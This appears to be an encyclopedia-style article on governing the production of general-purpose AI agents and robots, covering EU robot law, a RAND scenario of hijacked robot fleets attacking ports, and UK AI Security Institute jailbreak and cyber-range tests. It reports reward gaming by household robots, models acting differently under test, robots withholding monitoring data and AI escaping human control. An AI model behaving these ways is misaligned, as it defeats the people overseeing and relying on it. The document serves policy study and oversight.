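# Public oversight of who may build capable general-purpose AI agents and robots, and how it could be organised

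## The idea of controlling who may build capable general-purpose agents

Public control over the production of general-purpose AI agents is a proposal in AI governance under which an institution with a public mandate, rather than the developer alone, would decide who may build and release AI systems that can pursue many kinds of goals, including systems that operate robots. The institution would make ethical judgments about what a system may do to the people around it. It would also be responsible for security, and would try to keep dangerous systems away from thieves and attackers and under the control of the people who run them.

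In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) ran three experiments with a so-called ethical robot, which evaluates the consequences of its actions before choosing one. They found it remarkably easy to make the robot competitive or even aggressive, because the AI needed for ethical behaviour can also be used for unethical behaviour. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent the misuse of robots, so governance backed by legislation must do so. Approving a robot's conduct therefore gives little assurance unless the approving body also checks who can alter its software.

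Writers on the subject have not agreed on a name or a design. They have proposed review boards, a federal risk board, a treaty with a panel of experts and an international licensing authority. The Millennium Project (2024), a think tank for futures research, asked how effective several designs would be. One was a United Nations agency with one division for narrow AI and frontier models and another solely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from the same organisation, Glenn argues that even if states agreed on the conditions under which AGI should begin, they would still need a global system to enforce them.

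### Basic terms

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals over many steps with little human direction, whether it runs as software or in a robot's body. It need not match humans at everything, so the term is broader than AGI. Production means all the stages of making a working agent available: chips, training, testing, building a body if it has one, and release. Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

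Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, as a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Several laws use training compute to trigger duties because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

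The instruments of control are easy to confuse. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and puts it into a household robot that cleans, carries and cooks.

A company with a duty to register must tell an authority that it is training a model or selling a robot, but it can proceed without waiting for consent. If a licence is required, the company must obtain it before starting, and the authority can refuse it, limit it (for example, by banning use near infants) or withdraw it later. The robotics research project *Brains on Board*, whose ethics statement appears in *Autonomous Visual Navigation* (2022), adopted the principle that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, and supported a registration and licensing scheme for future products.

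An evaluation tests what a model or robot can do or tends to do. Gündoğar and Niauronis (2023), in *Overview of Potential Risks of Artificial General Intelligence Robots*, repeat some examples that Google researchers drew up for a household robot. The robot might knock over a bookcase because that lets it mop faster, or mess up a room for the reward of cleaning it again. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Behaviour it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an infant's bedroom. Testers can look for these behaviours and record what they find without deciding whether anyone may buy the robot.

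Certification goes a step further. An authorised assessor compares the findings with a written standard and attests that the robot, or the company, meets it. In an audit, someone outside the team responsible examines whether stated rules and claims hold, such as whether the tests took place as the company says, or whether it guards the model's files as closely as it promised. A company can therefore fail its audit even if its robot passes its tests. Verification is how an oversight body establishes for itself that declarations are true and complete. For example, if a company declares one training run, the body must be able to confirm that there was no second one.

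Errors in a model also matter more when it controls a robot. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many contexts, but warn that putting AGI in robots with high mobility and dexterous hands could introduce significant systemic vulnerabilities.

### Early proposals

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, written in the early 2010s, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed research review boards like those that review medical studies. A team of AI experts with training in ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work, such as automating mail sorting or spellchecking, would go ahead. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions, ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. Safety research would be encouraged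 as long as its risks were in proportion to its benefits. The boards would also have a further ethical role, because Yampolskiy and Fox thought that an AGI modelled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it wrong.

They had two precedents in mind. Since the 1970s, institutional review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences and, despite limited formal powers, have changed how researchers run experiments. In 1975, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA set containment standards and ruled out some experiments, such as the cloning of pathogens. Scientists have largely followed those rules, even though breaking them might have given someone an edge over rivals. Both precedents come from universities and published science, whereas much work on advanced AI takes place in companies, which, as Gündoğar and Niauronis observe,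 publish less of it.

The sorting step has held up less well. It requires a reviewer to tell from a proposal whether the resulting system will be narrow or general. In 2020 OpenAI developed GPT-3, a language model that could do a wide variety of tasks without being trained specifically for them. According to Gündoğar and Niauronis, there was a consensus that GPT-3 was not AGI, but some observers considered it too advanced to count as narrow. A board that had to classify every system as one or the other would have had no category for it.

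Other early plans gave the state a larger role. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, describes the American judge Richard Posner's proposal for a law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The survey credits Wilson with the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which states would have to regulate or even temporarily prohibit AGI research, or any other line of research, if a body of experts agreed that it gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern". Wilson also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, mechanisms to monitor the abuse of dangerous technologies, and oversight of scientific publications, so his plan combines ethical oversight and security more fully than the others. McGinnis, whose views the survey also covers,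 instead wanted the government to leave AGI development unregulated and fund research on safe AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted regulation among the most promising medium-term responses, though they thought it unlikely to come soon.

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, an article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology* from about 2016, the lawyers Castel and Castel asked what controls states should place on the production and use of autonomous machines, from weapons to machines that might one day surpass human intelligence in every field. They thought a general prohibition would be futile because powerful states would want the economic advantage and blocking research has not stopped technologies before. They preferred that all members of the United Nations develop superintelligent machines together, as groups of states had built the International Space Station. The machines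 would be the common heritage of mankind, the legal status that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives to the deep seabed, so no state or company could appropriate them. Building would remain with the states jointly, but public bodies and private firms could get a licence to use the technology for peaceful purposes, under the control of an international authority.

Castel and Castel also suggested that programmers write two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into the software, the ones that forbid harm to humans and require obedience. Yampolskiy and Fox had already rejected that approach, noting that Asimov designed his laws to make good plots and that a system smarter than its makers could get around any fixed constraint on its behaviour. An inspector could check the software for such rules if they were reliable, but otherwise an oversight body has to judge what the whole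 system is trying to achieve. Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that nobody could prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals.

Gündoğar and Niauronis make a similar demand after reviewing chatbots, humanoid robots and armed drones. Because a single flawed system could cause enormous problems, they call for coordinated, legally binding international agreements that set strict rules for engineering and programming. They do not specify which body would write these rules, and they do not propose licences or inspections.

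### The argument for control in advance

These authors make the case for prior control in pieces. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that capable general-purpose agents could do are irreversible.
2. Liability after the event neither deters such harms nor repairs them.
3. Production is concentrated and visible enough for a public body to control it.
4. A public body can judge the risk better than the developer alone.

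If the harm is irreversible and liability fails, control has to come before the harm occurs. Concentrated production would make such control feasible, and the reason to give it to a public body would be that body's better judgement.

Yampolskiy and Fox argue that the harm could be irreversible because people could not take power back from an agent far more capable than they are. If its goals left out human welfare, such an agent would compete with people for the matter and energy they need to live. Copying could also make harm irreversible, though less dramatically. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI could be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and so could spread quickly. The maker of the household robot can recall a faulty arm but not a model that strangers have copied onto their own machines.

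The main objection is that the case for control rests on theory about systems nobody has built. Sotala and Yampolskiy review several sceptics' views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats. Bryson expected its dangers to be no worse than those of other technologies, and McDermott saw no good example of an algorithm that could be improved indefinitely. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply by comparing AGI with asteroids. On one estimate, an impact that threatens civilisation happens once in 100,000 years, a chance of about 0.1% per century, and people still think the danger worth studying. They thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely than such an impact.

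The comparison supports research better than it supports licensing. Watching the sky costs little and stops nobody from working, whereas refusing a licence can deprive a company of its product and the public of whatever good it would have done. The source of the warnings has changed since 2015. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, an American news site, cites a Reuters report on the draft prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against claims by shareholders, so the statement is weak evidence of how likely the harm is, but it makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders hold.

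Liability fails partly because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose the household-robot company is worth $10 billion and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that removes the danger for $100 million would be well worth the money to the public, but not to the company. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only by as much as insurers can pay. The article in Common Dreams adds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe.

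Another question is whom to hold liable, which Castel and Castel examined for autonomous weapons. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so the possible defendants are the programmer, the superior in charge of the machine, the commander and the political leader. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused understood the consequences of the decision. A victim who sued a state would have to show that the act was attributable to that state, and might be unable to do so if the machine was no longer under anyone's effective control.

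Liability does work, however, for most of what a household robot is likely to do. A large company can easily pay for a smashed bookcase or even a burnt-down house, and the fear of such bills makes manufacturers careful. Lawmakers can also strengthen the deterrent. The article in Common Dreams asks Congress to consider making executives and directors personally responsible, under civil and criminal law, as well as requiring a licence. That proposal makes sense only if the threat of punishment deters somebody. So the case against liability holds for harms too large for anyone to pay for, and it depends mostly on the claim that such harms are possible. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law for the machines as well, arguing that people need not care much what robots want if the robots respect their property. Yampolskiy and Fox answer that a system more powerful than the state could evade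 monitoring and resist punishment.

Whether production is visible enough to control depends on which stage is being controlled and when. Castel and Castel feared that practically any computer engineer with a personal computer could work in secret. Ten years later, the article in Common Dreams gives two reasons for hope that production can be controlled: the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and frontier training needs huge data centres. Both views can be right, because altering a finished model takes far less equipment than training a new one.

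As for judgement, the developer has an obvious interest in going ahead. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it under terms it cannot cancel, and a long pause would leave it paying for idle machines. Good intentions have been a poor substitute for outside control. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* finds many sound principles in the field but little evidence that they have changed practice. On the other hand, the developer knows its model best. A public body may lack the staff to keep up with it, or may fall into regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Argument alone will not settle these two premises. The seven cases that follow, from a European plan for a robot agency to an international inspectorate, test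 them.

### Four questions for every case

The oversight body could control research, training, the finished model, the robot or its use. Yampolskiy and Fox would have it control research proposals, and Castel and Castel would have it control use. If only the household robot needed a licence, the company could put the same model into other products without one.

Wilson used experts' concern as the trigger for control. This allows a response to surprises, but it is open to dispute. A numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute, is easier to apply, but a developer can plan to stay just below it.

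Oversight bodies differ in their powers. Posner's board could have forbidden a project. Other bodies can only test, advise or publish, so their influence depends on whether developers and governments listen.

The early authors offer least on how the body would check compliance. Wilson wanted mechanisms to monitor abuses. Castel and Castel considered a system like the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubted that it would stop a state that cheated from gaining a strategic lead over states that complied.

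## Robots: the European Parliament's plan for a robot agency, and the product law that exists

In February 2017 the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked for a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, a register of advanced robots, and ethical rules for the people who build and use them. The resolution grew out of two years' work by the Parliament's legal affairs committee, whose working group met ten times and heard scientists, lawyers and other interested parties (Mańko, *New laws needed for robots*, 2017). Members voted for it by more than three to one, but it was not binding. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, could refuse the request as long as it gave reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules*, 2017).

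### What the agency would have done

The plan covered "smart robots", which the European Parliament defined as robots that gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with their environment, adapt their behaviour to their surroundings, have at least a minor physical support and are not alive. Learning from experience was an optional fifth feature. The definition did not depend on generality or capability. A vacuum cleaner that maps a flat would meet it, but a software agent that writes code or trades shares probably would not, however capable it was.

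Parliament left the Commission to decide which categories of robot would have to be on the register. The main purpose was traceability. Parliament also suggested giving each robot a registration number, which anyone dealing with the robot could use to look up its compensation fund, who had paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. Registration in this form helps victims after an accident, but it doesn't give officials an opportunity to stop a dangerous robot beforehand.

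The agency would have had an advisory role. Parliament wanted it to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts, who would monitor robots across industries, identify good practice and recommend regulation. It might also have kept the register. The resolution did not give it power to refuse a product, enter a factory or fine a company. Testing, certification and market approval would have stayed with the member states, and approval in one state would have been valid across the EU.

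Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* welcomed the agency by comparing robots with airliners, which people trust because of tough safety certification and robust accident investigation. The comparison supports a stronger agency than the one Parliament described, since aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Parliament did provide for some of what an accident investigator needs. It wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records their actions and the logic behind their decisions. It also wanted source code, input data and construction details to be available after an accident, but it did not say who would investigate.

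### The code, the committees and the licences

A charter annexed to the resolution contained the ethical part of the plan. The European Parliament held that nobody could convert Asimov's laws into machine code and that they had to be directed at designers, producers and operators, whereas Castel and Castel wanted programmers to write two of the laws into the software. Parliament's voluntary code for robotics engineers rests on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's free choice and distributing benefits fairly. Under the code, engineers should disclose dangers promptly and make a robot's actions reversible where possible, and research funders should request a risk assessment with every proposal.

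The research ethics committees would have had more power than the agency. Each would review research involving human participants at its own institution. Its members would include lay people as well as people with scientific, ethical and legal backgrounds, and none could have a conflict of interest. Research organisations would monitor an approved project until it ended. If a committee judged that researchers were conducting a study unethically, it should consider withdrawing approval, and the work should stop. These committees are close to the review board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, but they would review only research with human participants, so a company that trained a powerful robot controller entirely in simulation would not need to apply.

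The licence for designers lists thirteen duties. Designers should build in privacy, security and "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", make the robot's decisions traceable, and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot. They should analyse how predictable the robot is when people use it, including how the robot or its users might fail. They may not deploy it without safeguards for its safety, efficacy and reversibility of operation. They should obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing the robot in a real environment or involving people in its development.

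The licence for users is shorter and contains both rights and prohibitions. Users may operate a robot without fear of physical or psychological harm and may expect it to do the tasks its makers designed it for. They must accept that any robot is limited in what it can perceive and do, and they must respect other people's privacy, for example by switching off cameras during intimate procedures. They may not collect personal information without explicit consent or turn a robot into a weapon.

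The two documents are in substance a professional code and a set of terms of use, not licences that an authority can refuse or withdraw. They do not specify who would issue them, how anyone would apply or what would happen to a designer who ignored them. The ban on weapons, for example, applies to the owner, who can break it at home unseen. It places no duty on the manufacturer, who could at least make it harder to convert a robot into a weapon.

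### Electronic personality and the Commission's answer

Most of the public argument about the resolution concerned the idea of creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good the damage they caused. This was the last of six ways of handling liability that Parliament had listed for the Commission to explore, among them compulsory insurance and compensation funds. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against the idea (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). By April more than 150 experts had signed it. According to Euronews (2018), they called the proposed status "nonsensical", thought that science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots, and warned that legal personality for a robot could breach human rights law.

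They also argued that electronic personhood would let manufacturers avoid liability, as MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported. Suppose a household robot burns down a block of flats and does €5 million of damage. If the robot is the liable person and its fund holds €1 million, the neighbours lose €4 million. The manufacturer loses only what it paid into the fund, so it has less reason to spend money on making the next robot safer. Another of Parliament's six options would have created the same problem without an electronic person, by limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a compensation fund. That option drew much less attention.

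The dispute probably did not cause the agency plan to fail. The signatories wanted EU rules for robots and AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots*. The Commission had also already chosen its approach about ten months before Nevejans wrote. On 16 May 2017 it announced measures on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, recognised Parliament's report as crucial, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The article also describes Sparc, an existing European robotics partnership of public bodies, researchers and companies that also examines ethical and legal questions.

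The EU never set up the robot agency or the general register. Parliament also abandoned electronic personality in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, does address Parliament's concern about machines that learn. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

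### A humanoid robot under the Machinery Regulation

The main EU law on the safety of robots as machines will be the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet health and safety requirements, compile a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity before it puts the CE mark on the product. It can do all of this alone for most machines, but for a short list of categories it must bring in a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has found competent and notified to the Commission.

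The list has no entry for humanoid robots, but two of its entries can still cover one. These are for safety components, and systems built into a machine, that perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves wholly or partly through machine learning.

The household robot from the previous section could also have two legs, two arms and a control system that learns. A language model would plan the chores, a trained controller would move the limbs, and a separate system would stop the arms when a person came too close. If that safety system is a laser scanner with fixed rules, the manufacturer can usually do its own assessment of the robot, but if it is a neural network that keeps learning to recognise people, a notified body must examine it.

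The controller is a harder case. A humanoid that loses its balance could fall on a child, so keeping upright may be a safety function, in which case the controller would need outside examination too. It is also less clear whether a network that learned everything before the sale and has not changed since counts as self-evolving. The manufacturer answers these questions first, in its own risk assessment, and it has a financial interest in concluding that no outside examination is needed.

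The notified body can examine the design and a specimen of the product, approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit separately. If it refuses a certificate, the manufacturer may not sell the robot in the EU. A private testing company can therefore block the sale of some robots, a power that Parliament never proposed for its agency. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test products and order a recall.

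Most of the requirements are physical, but some deal with autonomy. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, the manufacturer must keep that data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must protect safety software against tampering. These rules make parts of Parliament's proposals for a black box and a kill switch legally binding.

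The notified body must examine only the systems that perform safety functions, not the general capability of the model that plans the chores. It need not find out whether a stranger could talk the robot into unlocking the door, whether the model can write malicious software, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The manufacturer should consider foreseeable hazards of that kind in its risk assessment, but nobody outside the company has to check that part of the assessment before the robot is sold. The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer, which may have no connection with the robot.

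The phrase "defined task" fits a general-purpose robot badly. A manufacturer can define a welding arm's task precisely, but for a household humanoid it would have to write something like "housework", which includes handling knives and bleach and caring for a sleeping infant. The alternative is to list the permitted chores, which would remove much of what makes the robot worth buying.

### Standards for humanoids at ISO and in China

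Manufacturers usually show that they meet such requirements by following technical standards. The European Parliament had already welcomed ISO/TC 299, the robotics committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, and its standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Both suit machines that are safe when they stop, such as a wheeled robot that can cut its power in an emergency and stand still. A two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its power, so in 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

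China's government has mainly tried to speed up production. In late 2023 its industry ministry issued guidance calling for an innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025. In July 2024 a group of Shanghai organisations published non-binding governance guidelines recommending that makers ensure humanoids do not threaten people's safety or dignity. These standards and recommendations do not require makers to get permission to build.

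### RAND on robots that run on general AI

Product law assumes that a dangerous robot hurts the people near it. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine the danger of many robots going wrong at once. They start by observing that the robots in use will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. If millions of mobile, dexterous robots share a weakness, an attacker or an AI system out of human control could take them over with one software update. In their worst scenario, robots and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless vehicles block the roads and hijacked locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and a third of the country's container capacity passes through it.

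The scenario shows how such an attack could work, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. Each part of the scenario requires a security failure that existing rules already try to prevent. The scenario adds the risk that many failures happen together. A manufacturer can insure against a thousand independent accidents, but a thousand simultaneous ones could bankrupt both the manufacturer and its insurer.

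Vermeer and colleagues arrange the remedies in a pyramid, with safe design at the base, then physical security and cybersecurity, and law at the top, including bans on the riskiest combinations of features. One possible rule would require the software that directly controls a robot to use narrow AI rather than AGI, though an AGI could help to produce the narrow AI. Another would stop AGI from writing or downloading such software without a person's authorisation. Robots might receive updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, which would prevent a mass takeover by radio. They might also carry receivers that keep them out of forbidden zones and shut them down safely.

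Some of these rules are in tension. A receiver that lets the authorities stop every robot in a city would also be a target for attackers, so its encryption and the people who hold its keys become critical. The ban on AGI in controllers has a different problem, which is that a robot could comply with its wording while a general model still decided what the robot did. In the household robot, a general model could plan the chores, including how to use a knife, and pass simple commands such as "pick up the knife" to a narrow controller.

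Their principle of least functionality is easier to apply. Under this principle, which comes from cybersecurity, a machine should have only the features its job requires, and the maker must justify each addition. A vacuum cleaner needs no hands, and a lifting robot for the elderly needs only a limited grip. If hackers take over either machine, its motors limit the damage they can do. The drawback is that general usefulness is the main reason to build a humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues accept this. They find few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost, and they think broad bans are neither desirable nor feasible except in the most sensitive cases.

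Inspecting each robot would also be hard at this scale. If one inspector could examine two robots every working day, or about 500 a year, checking a million robots a year would take 2,000 inspectors. Type approval avoids this by examining one specimen for the whole series, but it works only while the other robots match the specimen, and an update can change them all at once.

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that the United States should start designing dedicated institutions now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. Their model is aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Transportation Safety Board and the Transportation Security Administration manage different parts of the risk. They do not say whether robots need one new agency or several, or whether existing agencies could do the work.

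### Central production with a means of stopping it

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers in robotics, biology and philosophy, proposes much tighter control of robots that reproduce. Each robot has a digital specification, comparable to DNA, that describes its body and controller. Software selects robots that do their task well and mixes or mutates their specifications, and then 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. Laboratories in Cambridge and Bristol had built automated or semi-automated facilities of this kind by the time the paper appeared. Engineers cannot know in advance what robots will result, because they design the process that produces the robots rather than the robots themselves.

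Eiben and colleagues fear that such robots could multiply until they used up local resources, or evolve harmful shortcuts, such as taking houses apart for the stones. The robots might also come to manage people's lives because they were better at it. To keep control, the researchers propose that robots should reproduce only in one or a few central facilities. The operators could count the robots, cap the number built per day, test each new one before releasing it, and shut the process down with a kill switch. They could also test each robot's specification for safety before building it, and delete any that failed.

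The paper describes several ways this could fail. Robots might reproduce elsewhere, which it calls very unlikely, or stop sharing the data that operators need to monitor them, which it calls more realistic. It suggests controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs and fitting each robot with a data recorder. People might also grow fond of the robots and hesitate to use the switch, particularly if the robots evolved big eyes or appealing sounds. Using the switch at all may be wrong if evolving robots deserve moral consideration as a form of life. The paper does not say who should run the facilities or who could order them to stop.

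Some of this carries over to ordinary humanoids. Factories make them in a limited number of places, so an authority could count them, cap output or halt a production line. It could also control the supply of a scarce part, much as other proposals would control advanced chips. But a central facility controls only the number and design of bodies. Owners of evolving robots could get a new kind of robot only from the facility, whereas owners of humanoids can get what amounts to a new robot by downloading software. Halting production also would not affect the robots already in people's homes.

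### Should control fall on the body or the model?

Capable robots could have their own regulator, or the authorities could leave the robot's body to ordinary product law and concentrate on the model that runs it. In *RoboEthics in COVID-19*, Maddahi, Kalvandi and colleagues (2021) want a separate organisation to oversee robotics development and ensure safety and transparency. They observe that in Canada universities and funders had written guidelines but lacked the authority to enforce them.

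Eiben and colleagues point out that a robot with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm if it is strong or has many others to cooperate with. A regulator that looked only at the most capable models would miss such a robot. The danger also depends on where a model is used. The same model may be harmless in a toy and lethal in a machine that lifts patients, and someone who evaluates it in a data centre sees neither machine. Physical limits on a robot still hold when its software fails. A motor too weak to crush a hand will not do so whatever instructions it receives, and nobody knows how to give a comparable guarantee about the behaviour of a large neural network. Robots are also easier to find than software because they pass through factories and ports, carry serial numbers and need spare parts.

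One argument for controlling the model is that a single model can run a million robots of many makes. An authority could examine it once, while a robot regulator would have to repeat that work for every product. The examination would also cover the same model when it runs without a body and does damage through computer networks. In RAND's scenario, nearly everything that turns a fleet of useful machines into an army is software: the shared weakness, the malicious update, the planning and the coordination. Inspectors who tested only physical properties such as grip strength would find none of it. Jibo, a home robot described by Maddahi and colleagues, shows how much a robot can depend on software elsewhere. After the company was sold and its servers were shut down, the robots began to malfunction and eventually stopped working for good. Whoever runs the servers for such robots can change or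 stop all of them remotely.

Control of the model stops working, however, once strangers have copies they can install in any robot with enough onboard computing power. The authorities would then have to control the hardware instead. But hardware limits strict enough to make a robot safe with any model would rule out most useful humanoids.

A physical body makes an AI system more dangerous, but product law was made for most of the added danger. On balance, a notified body that can refuse a certificate is a better safeguard against injuries such as crushed fingers than an advisory agency would have been. General capability is better examined in the model, before it is installed in a robot. However, a manufacturer can sell a certified humanoid with a modest model and replace that model a year later with a far more capable one. If the safety systems stay the same, the Machinery Regulation may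 not require any outside examination of the change, and an evaluator of the new model may not know that it will control a robot. The simplest remedy would be a rule that treats a robot as a new product when its main model is replaced. A notified body could then test the model and the robot together, although it would need staff who understand both.

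## The UK AI Security Institute: a public tester without the power to forbid

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests the most capable AI models, often before release, for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or acting outside human control. The institute can only report what it finds, unlike a notified body, which can keep a robot off the EU market.

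### Status, money and access

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for a public tester because developers test their own models to no common standard, and because only governments can test for threats to national security, which requires very sensitive knowledge. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, added a team on criminal misuse, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This leaves other bodies to make many of the ethical judgements that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted their review boards to make.

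AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chairs it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a government statement from the end of November 2026, mentions another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

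The institute has no founding statute and no power to demand access to a model. It relies on agreements with developers, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. OpenAI has a similar agreement with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026. Some developers let the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what the model itself can do. The institute has no binding rules to check developers against. No threshold triggers a test, and the developer decides whether to release the model whatever the result.

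The institute publishes research papers, test results for named models, and software, including Inspect, a testing framework that anyone has been able to use since April 2024. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the first Frontier AI Trends Report, of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests and makes no policy recommendations. The testers used to need only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with the next generation of models. They could still get round the protections of every system they tried.

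When Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026, the institute had no legal means of getting it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model and had given no explanation, and that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice within a month. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last,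 he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government presents the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, as its answer to AI-assisted attacks. The bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on the organisations that attackers might target. In its statement, Downing Street describes no new power for the institute and only asks AI companies to be transparent and work with it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said October's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

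### Attacks on a simulated company network

Much of the institute's best-known work in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial plant.

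Nobody defended the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The success rate is also very uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in May a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

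The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had defeated the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reservations: the developer's safeguards were off, no human security team responded, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

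If a law tied a developer's duties to a score on a particular test, the test could become useless within months. Someone would have to keep building harder tests, and even specialists can misjudge how long a new one will stay useful.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of authorised work

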